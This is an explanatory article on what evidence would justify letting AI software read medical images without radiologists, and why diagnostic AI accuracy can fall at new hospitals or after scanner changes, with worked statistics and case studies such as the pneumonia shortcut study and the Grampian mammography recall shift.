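# What evidence would justify removing radiologists from reading an imaging modality, and why AI accuracy may not carry over between hospitals and machines

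## What it means to remove the reader, and how accuracy is measured

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body. A technologist positions the patient and takes the image. A reader, usually a radiologist, interprets it and is responsible for the result. Each type of imaging, such as mammography, chest radiography, CT or ultrasound, is a modality. Companies have sold software that helps with reading since the early 2000s, and the current generation learns which patterns go with disease from large collections of past images. Nearly all of it is used alongside a radiologist. Some hospital managers would now like to use it without one, at least for some modalities, and the dispute is over what they would have to show first.

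Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, put the case bluntly at a forum in New York on 25 March 2026. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he had breast screening in mind: software would do the first read, and radiologists would check only the images it called abnormal. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the same audience that his system's AI was "actually better than human beings" at this. For women not at high risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) credits the "better than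 human beings" remark to Katz.)

Radiologists objected at once. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, predicted immediate harm and deaths from AI-only reading. Radiology Business cites no study for his prediction or for Lubarsky's figure. Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the savings. In a talk that AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covers, he put radiology labour at under 1% of his department's budget.

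In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth points out that current AI systems are approved only for decision support and that their makers disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists, so he has a stake in their staying. An order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, supports him on detection software. It states that such a device "is not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

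The rules that Katz treats as the obstacle also shape the evidence. The American College of Radiology (2026) notes in a letter to the FDA that, for several kinds of product, the agency asks manufacturers to show improved reader performance, which means studying radiologists as they use the software. Even if New York changed its regulations, those studies would still be about radiologists using software.

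### From aid to sole reader

Hospitals can hand over the reading by degrees.

1. Software as an aid. It marks a suspicious region or scores how suspicious a finding looks, and a radiologist reads the whole image.
2. Software as a sorter of the queue. It moves an image with a possible emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the list. A radiologist still reads everything, so a miss costs the patient time.
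3. Software in place of the second reader. European breast-screening programmes usually have two people read every mammogram, a practice called double reading, and here software takes one of the two seats. The Berlin company Vara received European certification for this use in October 2025, according to the German web magazine Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen*.
4. Rule-out. Software issues the result for examinations it classes as normal or low risk, with no human looking, and humans read the rest.
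5. Software as sole reader. It issues every result, normal or abnormal.

Katz's plan is rule-out, which could affect a large share of screening because most screening images are normal. Vara puts the share at around 97%. In PRAIM, a study of Vara's software among more than 460,000 women in German screening, the software classed 59.4% of mammograms as normal. A programme that relied on those classifications would leave more than half of its mammograms unread by a radiologist. Leaders of the two main US radiology societies therefore counted rule-out as autonomous AI when they asked the FDA to hold off on it, in a letter that Ridley describes in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Whether the law allows such reports is a separate question in both the United Kingdom and New York.

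European regulators have since allowed rule-out in breast screening. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes Vara's September 2026 announcement of the first CE mark (the European Union's certificate for sale) for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. So not all regulators limit such software to assisting radiologists.

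At the first three steps, a person looks at every image and may see what the software missed. In *This job has become the ultimate case study*, Eadicicco quotes Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, who told CNN that much of an algorithm's performance comes from an expert's review of its output. If he is right, accuracy figures from assisted reading measure the person and the software together, and can't show how accurate the software would be alone.

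Radiologists are admittedly an imperfect check on AI software. *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of twelve publications from 2022 to 2025, describes a large experiment in which AI help improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Wrong suggestions from the software raised their error rates. On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a manufacturer's petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. The petition claimed that radiologists readily notice changes in the software that affect safety. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency answered that nobody may know an individual patient's true disease state until after a misdiagnosis.

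Rule-out removes the radiologist's imperfect check on missed cancers. If the software labels a cancer normal, the woman gets a letter saying she is well, and no one looks again until she has symptoms or her next screen is due. A radiologist still reviews false alarms and can dismiss them. When software is the sole reader, false alarms also go unchecked and lead to further scans and biopsies. The case for rule-out therefore depends on how much disease the software misses, while a sole reader must also raise few false alarms.

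Vara uses a monitoring system to compensate for the absence of a human reader. The company says that it sets a threshold for each site, tracks changes in the mammography hardware and daily performance signals, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the signals leave fixed limits. That should help when performance drifts across a whole site, but it is harder to see how these signals could identify an individual woman whose cancer the software has just passed as normal. Constantin also observes that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode from the one the company now has a certificate for. Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for that certificate, which it may well be, but radiologists were still working at the step the study tested.

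### One thousand patients

The usual measures of accuracy can all be calculated from one small table. Suppose software reads the images of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called abnormal | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Called normal | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the software labels abnormal, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels normal, here 855 of 950, also 90%. The five diseased patients it labels normal, in the lower left cell, matter most for rule-out.

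Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. The software gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the score above which an examination counts as abnormal. With a lower threshold, the same software might catch 48 of the 50, but it would also call 190 healthy patients abnormal instead of 95. Sensitivity would rise to 96% and specificity would fall to 80%.

Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the software gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Here there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.96 means that the diseased patient scores higher in 45,600 of them. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a high AUC can't justify removing a reader on its own. If a hospital buys a new machine whose slightly different images lower every score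 by ten points, the ranking doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.96. But some diseased patients who used to score just above the threshold now score below it, and under rule-out they go home.

Lubarsky's 3 in 10,000 is a different measure, the share of negative results that are wrong. In the table, that share is 5 of 860, or about 58 in 10,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss one patient and correctly clear 891, so about 11 in 10,000 of its negatives would be wrong. The rate would be about five times lower only because fewer patients were ill. In a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, calling every scan normal would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. An error rate of 3 in 10,000 in that population would imply a sensitivity of roughly 95%, which is good. With 2 cancers per 1,000 women, the same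 rate would imply about 85%. The claim can't be converted into a sensitivity without the number of cancers.

Filling in the table also requires deciding which patients had the disease. The evidence used to decide this is the reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up, or the verdict of an expert panel. For monitoring software in daily use, the American College of Radiology (2025) treats the radiologist's final report as the main clinical reference standard. This is practical because every patient has a report. But if the software finds a tumour the radiologist overlooked, it counts as a false alarm, and if both overlook the tumour, it counts as a correct negative. Under rule-out, radiologists don't write reports for the patients the software clears, so a programme needs another way to learn about its misses. For screening, that mostly means waiting to see who is later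 diagnosed with cancer.

### Where the test cases come from

In internal validation, a developer trains the software on some of a hospital's images and tests it on the rest. The test images are new to the software but come from the same machines and staff and similar patients. External validation tests the software on images from centres that supplied none of the training data. Only external validation gives evidence of how the software will perform at another hospital. *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* says a major weakness of the field is that many studies use one centre's images or one vendor's system. The review covers twelve hand-picked publications, so it gives an informed impression of the problem rather than a measure of how common it is.

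In a retrospective study, researchers run the software on stored images whose outcomes they already know. This is cheap, and it lets them add diseased cases so that there are enough to measure, but the mix of cases then no longer resembles a clinic's. In a prospective study, researchers make a plan first, then collect cases and follow the patients. This includes the patients who actually come to the clinic, and it reveals failures that an archive may hide, such as scans that never reach the software or that it can't process.

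Prospective studies are scarce. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for registered prospective trials of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices and found them for 34. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of the 1,059 radiology devices had such trials. The search would have missed unregistered studies, so the true number is probably higher. The team proposes prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and multicentre trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. That may be reasonable for a device that assists a radiologist. But 2,000 women in breast screening would include about a dozen cancers, far too few to tell a safe rule-out system from a dangerous one, which is one reason the EDITH trial takes in some 700,000 women.

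### What differs from one place to the next

Accuracy can change between sites because of differences in the patients, the centre, the machine or the technologist. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for any such difference between the data used to develop the software and the data it analyses in use.

Patient populations differ in how many people are ill, which changes the share of negative results that are wrong, as shown above. They also differ in how ill those people are. Advanced disease is easier for software to detect than the small, early tumours seen in a screening unit, so sensitivity measured on a ward full of patients with advanced disease will overstate the software's sensitivity in screening.

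Centres have their own protocols, referral habits and computer systems. The American College of Radiology's 2025 letter lists a new imaging protocol, a shift in referrals and the purchase of another hospital among the events that may call for retesting, even when the software has not changed. Machines vary because manufacturers turn the raw signal into a picture differently, and a difference that a radiologist hardly notices can still move the software's score across a threshold.

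Ultrasound depends more on the technologist than mammography or CT does, because a person holds the probe and decides what to record. Software that only reads the finished images can't find a lump that the probe never passed over. Jason McKellop, a radiologist quoted in a company announcement by DeepHealth (2026), calls breast ultrasound "highly complex" and "operator-dependent", with variation in how people acquire the images as well as in how they interpret them. DeepHealth sells software to reduce that variation.

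A new hospital usually has different patients, machines and staff, so a fall in accuracy there doesn't show which of these differences caused it. Separating their effects requires a study that changes one and keeps the others the same, and such studies are harder to find.

### The human reader as the standard of comparison

None of this would count against software if human readers were no better. They also miss disease and disagree with one another, so software should be compared with the reading that patients get now.

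PRAIM gives some idea of how many cancers current practice misses. Dr. Web reports that between July 2021 and February 2023, pairs of radiologists found 5.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.7 with it, with no rise in the rate of suspicious findings that led to further tests. If the two groups of women were alike, ordinary double reading missed at least about one in seven detectable cancers. The groups may have differed, though, because PRAIM compared them in routine practice and did not randomly assign women. More than half of the difference also came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous; its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The difference is therefore not quite an error rate, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that two careful radiologists catch nearly every cancer.

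Current practice also depends on the country. American centres usually have one radiologist read each screening mammogram, while European programmes usually have two. Software that matched one American radiologist might still find fewer cancers than the two radiologists it would replace in Germany.

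## A pneumonia detector tested at three hospital systems

In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a neural network (a program that learns visual patterns from labelled examples) that they said detected pneumonia at the level of a radiologist. The chest X-rays came from one hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network and tested it elsewhere. As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked whether such radiology software kept its accuracy at other hospitals.

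They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia labels came from radiologists' written reports. The team trained one version of the network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing, and used the Indiana films only to test. These are the AUCs:

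| Trained on | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | Both sets pooled | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH version fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai version fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither version showed a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that accuracy held up there, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH version in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

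The version trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC, 0.931, when tested on a mix of the two hospitals' films. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was therefore lower than on the mixed films, but at least as good as at either of the hospitals whose films it was trained on.

That inflated figure would have misled anyone planning rule-out. For each test set, the team used the known diagnoses to choose a threshold at which the software caught about 95% of pneumonias. The software correctly cleared 70.6% of the people without pneumonia on the mixed films but only 23.0% in Indiana, so most of the expected saving in radiologists' time would have disappeared. A hospital that installs software doesn't have known diagnoses for setting the threshold this way, and a fixed threshold can go wrong when the machine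 changes, as happened with a mammography system discussed in the next section.

### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Here the feature was the hospital, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH films. Training adjusts a network to fit the labels, so any pattern in the image that improves the fit can influence its scores. A network that recognises Mount Sinai films can fit the labels better on average by scoring those films higher, without using anything in the lungs.

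Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each film came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Some of the clues were obvious, such as the metal marker that technologists place in the corner of the film to show left or right. But cropping out the marker wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

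These results don't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, so the team tested this by changing only the pneumonia rates. They drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on films from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance had a similar effect (0.849 and 0.683). Making the hospital a better predictor of the pneumonia label therefore raised the network's score at the two original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

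### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 films, and pneumonia is present in 34% of A's films and 1% of B's. A model scores every film with its hospital's pneumonia rate, regardless of how the lungs look.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Score for every film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 340 | 660 | 0.34 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 | 0.01 |

Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs for the AUC.

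- In 340 × 990 = 336,600 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B. The model ranks these correctly.
- In 10 × 660 = 6,600 pairs, it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 234,300 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score. Ties count as half, which adds 117,150.

The AUC is (336,600 + 117,150) / 577,500, or about 0.79. When Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their real test films, the AUC was 0.861. It was higher because NIH supplied far more films than Mount Sinai, nearly all without pneumonia, so the rule ranked a larger share of the pairs correctly.

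Suppose the developer holds back a random fifth of the films for testing. The test set has 68 pneumonias among 200 films from A and 2 among 200 from B. The proportions are the same as before, so the AUC is again 0.79. Collecting ten times as many films from A and B would only make the 0.79 estimate more precise. A random split protects against a model that has memorised individual patients, but it copies the link between hospital and disease into the test set.

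The link doesn't hold at a third hospital. If the model treats all of that hospital's films like B's, it scores them all 0.01. Its AUC there is then 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and a rule-out system using it would send every pneumonia patient home. The same system would have seemed safe at B, where it would have cleared all 1,000 patients with only 10 errors, so 99% of its negative results would have been right.

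The developer could have caught this fault without a third hospital by calculating the AUC separately for A and B, since both would be 0.5. That check can miss finer shortcuts, though. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the computer archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Software built and tested at only one hospital could therefore use the machine as a clue to pneumonia, and lose accuracy when the hospital moves or replaces that machine.

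The three hospitals also differed in ways that make the exact losses hard to interpret. Most Mount Sinai films showed inpatients too ill to travel to the X-ray room, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two used. Some of the fall between NIH and Mount Sinai may come from this difference in labelling, but it can't explain the result of the experiment with adjusted rates, where the same labelling rules applied throughout.

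### COVID-19 detectors

When COVID-19 arrived, many teams quickly built detectors from public collections of chest X-rays. Often all the COVID-19 films came from one collection and all the others from another, so a film's source predicted its label perfectly. In the worked example, the model that ignores the lungs would then have an AUC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive films gathered largely from figures in scientific papers and the NIH collection as negatives. The networks did very well on films from those sources that were held back from training, but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Swapping the left-right marker on a film for one in the style of the COVID-19 collection raised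 the predicted odds of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish films, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did badly on outside data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work the next year (Allen School, 2021).

*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a more extreme result. The researchers trained one network to distinguish COVID-19 films from normal ones, then tested it with normal films from a different collection. Sensitivity was 96% and specificity was 0.00, so the network classified essentially every healthy person as infected. An accuracy figure based on the original collections would not have revealed this.

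The problem affected most of the field. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT. It found 2,212 studies, kept 61 after checking quality, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. (The published version counts 62, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.) The Healthcare in Europe article describes one kind of failure in which the non-COVID images came from children, so a model could succeed by telling children from adults.

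Better data collection seems to help. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to look for particular shortcuts in four COVID-19 collections. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts the researchers didn't look for.

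### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

Testing software at a new hospital reveals that it relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Software can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and it might still pass an external test because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes. But it would miss an untreated patient in the emergency department, who has no tube yet and most needs the diagnosis.

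Patients' characteristics can work the same way. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals outside the training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and a new one, a network can improve its average accuracy at the new hospital by detecting men, even though a patient's sex doesn't show whether their lungs are diseased.

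Networks can also predict race from chest X-rays. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who found that models that relied less on such demographic cues kept more of their accuracy and fairness in new settings. The paper also cites evidence that chest X-ray models have underdiagnosed Black patients.

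An overall accuracy figure can hide underdiagnosis in one group. Suppose 100 patients are ill, 80 from one group and 20 from another, and the software catches 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. Its sensitivity is 90% overall, but 95% in the first group and 70% in the second. At a hospital where most patients belong to the second group, the software would miss far more disease than the published figure suggests, even if it performed as well in each group as it had in testing.

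### How often accuracy falls

Zech and colleagues studied one disease at three hospital systems, but reviews give a broader picture. Suleman and colleagues summarise a review of 86 radiology algorithms, which found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Large losses are therefore the exception, but they are common enough that a hospital can't assume it will avoid one.

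Suleman and colleagues also ran their own search for CT and MRI studies published from 2022 to mid-2025. Only six studies from the 342 records met their criteria, and the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The review's most striking figure, a loss of up to 24 percentage points in specificity, comes from a single study of software that detects neck fractures on CT. Its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients. That study had only 50 patients without a fracture, so 24 points amounts to 12 people, and the true specificity could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. The review's table of studies also has at least one error, listing a model for MRI of the nasopharynx (the upper throat) as a detector of prostate cancer.

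Two less prominent results in the same table matter more for rule-out. Sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% in a chest CT study and from 79.5% to 74.3% in the nasopharynx study. A five-point drop means about 50 more missed patients for every 1,000 who are ill.

Shortcuts don't explain every fall in performance. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* used a public collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou and repeated the experiment on films from a hospital in Hainan, which confirmed the type of pneumonia with laboratory and clinical evidence. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, fell by as much as 0.19. The stricter diagnosis may have made the task harder. Researchers still report near-perfect results on the Guangzhou films, such as the 99.97% cross-validation accuracy in *Ensemble localized patch residual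 convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*. That paper's final test is more informative because it used a separate collection set aside for the purpose.

Some reviews find no drop in accuracy with external validation. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* covers software that detects macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Studies with external validation had an average sensitivity of 91%, compared with 90% for those without. But this compares different models in different studies, so it can't show whether any one model lost accuracy at a new site.

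### Models that kept their accuracy

The best example is a model for heart MRI. Wang, Yang and colleagues developed it on 7,900 people at one Beijing hospital and tested it on 1,819 people at seven others in China (*Screening and diagnosis of cardiovascular disease*, 2024). The scans came from machines by three manufacturers. Its AUC for telling diseased from normal hearts was 0.986 at the first hospital and 0.990 at the other seven.

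Several features of the study probably helped. All the training scans, diseased and normal, came from one hospital, so the model could not use the hospital as a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues' model did. The mix of patients was also similar, with normal hearts in 16% of people in the Beijing data and 22% at the other hospitals. The normal group was younger than the patients, by about ten years in Beijing and seven years elsewhere, so age could have been a shortcut that worked in both places. It would be a weak one, because if ages follow a bell curve, age alone would give an AUC of only about 0.69 in Beijing.

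A bigger reservation is that Wang and colleagues left out incomplete scans, poor-quality scans and cases on which the expert cardiologists couldn't agree, all of which an unattended system would receive. They also ran a more realistic test on 1,000 consecutive patients from 2023, of whom 961 had scans usable for screening. With specificity set at 90%, sensitivity was 94.6%, so the model missed about 43 of the 802 patients with heart abnormalities. This test was at the Beijing hospital, so it doesn't show how the model would perform on ordinary patients elsewhere. Wang and colleagues expect the model to complement cardiologists rather than replace them.

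Other models have been less accurate but kept their accuracy on outside data. In *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Prediction Model*, Al-Khanaty, Hennes and colleagues (2025) describe a prostate MRI model developed with 463 men at four centres. Its AUC was 0.804 internally and 0.801 externally, and they attribute this stability to consistent image processing across the sites. A different model reached only 0.64 to 0.68 in another multicentre group of 158 men. Even the stable model gives a man with significant cancer a lower risk score than a man without it in about one in five such pairs, so its stability doesn't make it a candidate for reading scans alone.

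A CT model for kidney masses came closer to specialists. *State of the art review of AI in renal imaging* (Sheikhy, Dehghani Firouzabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an external AUC of 0.80 for the model and 0.84 for specialist radiologists, and concludes that such software can match them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a small study can easily miss a real one. To show that software is no worse than radiologists, a study must set the largest acceptable loss in performance in advance and include enough patients to rule out a larger one.

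Training on more hospitals usually helps. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which models trained jointly beat single-site models on external data. The results from Zech and colleagues fit this, since their two-hospital model had the highest AUC in Indiana. But if the pooled hospitals have very different disease rates, the pooled test result can be misleading. Developers can balance the rates before training and report results for each hospital separately.

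Whether accuracy carries over also depends on the task. Software that measures an organ has to trace its outline, and knowing which hospital took the scan helps little with that. In polycystic kidney disease, where cysts enlarge the kidneys, doctors use kidney volume to judge how fast the disease will progress. *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume in Polycystic Kidney Disease* pooled 19 studies with 9,180 scans and found an average Dice score of 0.953, where 0 means the software's outline and a human's don't overlap and 1 means they are identical. In *Deep Learning Automation of Kidney, Liver, and Spleen Segmentation*, average volume errors on 30 external patients ranged from 1% for the spleen to 7% for the right kidney. The second test was small, and measuring a kidney already known to be diseased is a much narrower job than deciding whether a scan is normal.

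### Large pretrained models

The network that Zech and colleagues used is small by current standards, and they shrank each film to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards fine detail. They suspected that losing this detail made the network rely more on shortcuts. Newer models train on far larger and more varied collections before they are applied to a particular task. Sheikhy and colleagues describe one called Merlin, trained on more than 6 million abdominal CT images with their reports. Without further training for each finding, it identified 30 findings with an average F1 score of about 0.74. The breadth is impressive, but the accuracy is well short of what a hospital would need to leave scans unread. A larger model can still recognise the hospital from the image, so size alone doesn't remove the shortcut.

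Broadly trained models can also perform poorly on unusual patients. TotalSegmentator is a general-purpose program that outlines organs on CT. *Assessment of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease severity* reports that its median Dice score was 0.45 on patients with polycystic kidneys. The paper's own model, built for the disease, averaged 0.93 to 0.94 on internal test patients. TotalSegmentator's training data included some kidneys with cysts, but probably too few with the extreme distortion this disease causes.

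## A mammography system whose recall rate changed with the machine

The pneumonia network failed because it had learned shortcuts. Software without that fault can still go wrong at a new hospital if the images there shift its scores and nobody adjusts the threshold. This happened in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, where Aberdeen researchers tested a commercial breast-screening system called Mia on stored mammograms, in a study published in 2023.

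The mammograms came from 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the recall threshold at 0.1117. All five of the region's mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and had calibrated it on an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

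With Kheiron's threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. The screening service, which used two readers and a third to settle disagreements, recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, and the problem was the threshold.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, so it could set a threshold for the site. At the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped partway through the period. The jump came on a different date for each of four machines, and the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's accuracy changed little, with sensitivity going from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%.

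Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. These are the results on the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used for calibration:

| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Recalibration would have spared about 16,000 women a false alarm, but Mia would have missed 21 more cancers. That may be reasonable when a radiologist also reads every image, but it is harder to accept under rule-out.

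The 303 cancers are ones that the service's readers found, so they can't show whether Mia would find cancers that readers miss. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, provide some evidence. Mia would have flagged 47 of the 138 women who later had one. Flagging 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of them, so Mia was detecting something the readers had passed over, although a recall would not necessarily have led to a diagnosis. Even after recalibration, Mia's recall rate was above the 9% that UK screening standards allow.

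### How a machine changes the image

In mammography, X-rays pass through the breast, a detector records how many get through at each point, and the manufacturer's software turns those measurements into an image suited to the human eye.

Each step can alter the result. Detectors differ in how sharply they record fine detail, and they change as they age. A lower X-ray dose leaves more random speckle, which can obscure the tiny calcium deposits that sometimes accompany early cancer. Many machines have a grid that blocks scattered rays, and its design affects contrast and noise. The plate that flattens the breast comes in several shapes, each giving the breast a different thickness from front to back. Post-processing then sharpens edges, suppresses noise and adjusts contrast, but discards some information.

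A slight change across a whole image makes little difference to a radiologist, who mostly looks for shapes and compares one area with another. The same change can alter a neural network's score, because the network calculates that score from the pixel values, and many small changes in them can add up. Nobody knows exactly which image features determine a given product's score, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

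*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected technical data from test images on 498 UK machines and found that these settings vary a great deal within one country. The audit covered seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and all five processed their images differently. The audit did not run any AI software, so it doesn't show how much each difference would change an AI score.

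The exact cause of the jump in Grampian is also uncertain. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute it to a barely visible change in sharpness. But they describe a fourfold rise after an upgrade to version 1.10, whereas the Scottish data show a threefold rise after version 1.8.

On CT, slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel also affect how the images look. Staff choose the thickness of each slice, or cross-section of the body. A 5 mm slice averages all the tissue within it, so a 3 mm lung nodule looks fainter than it would on a 1 mm slice. The kernel is a filter that the scanner applies as it builds the image. A sharp kernel brings out edges along with noise, and a soft one smooths both. A single scan can therefore produce several different sets of images. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* cites studies in which differences between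 scanners harmed the performance of machine-learning software on CT and MRI.

### Why a good AUC can hide the fault

Suppose that the scores of healthy women follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that 5% of them exceed the threshold. The threshold must then be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If an upgrade raises every score by 0.6 standard deviations and the threshold stays the same, the threshold is only 1.645 − 0.6 = 1.045 standard deviations above the new mean. The share of healthy women recalled nearly triples, from 5% to 14.8%.

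Suppose the scores of women with cancer have the same spread as those of healthy women but a mean *d* standard deviations higher. The difference between the scores of a random woman with cancer and a random healthy woman has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An AUC of 0.95 requires a *d* of about 2.33. If the upgrade raises both groups' scores by the same amount, *d* and the AUC stay the same. Sensitivity changes because it is Φ(*d* − *t*), where *t* is the distance from the healthy mean to the threshold, and the upgrade changes *t*.

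| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0.6 standard deviations | 1.2% | 53% | 0.95 |
| None | 5.0% | 75% | 0.95 |
| Up 0.6 standard deviations | 14.8% | 90% | 0.95 |

If scores followed a bell curve, they would have to shift by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to raise recall from 10% to 30%, which is roughly what happened in Grampian. Real scores don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide.

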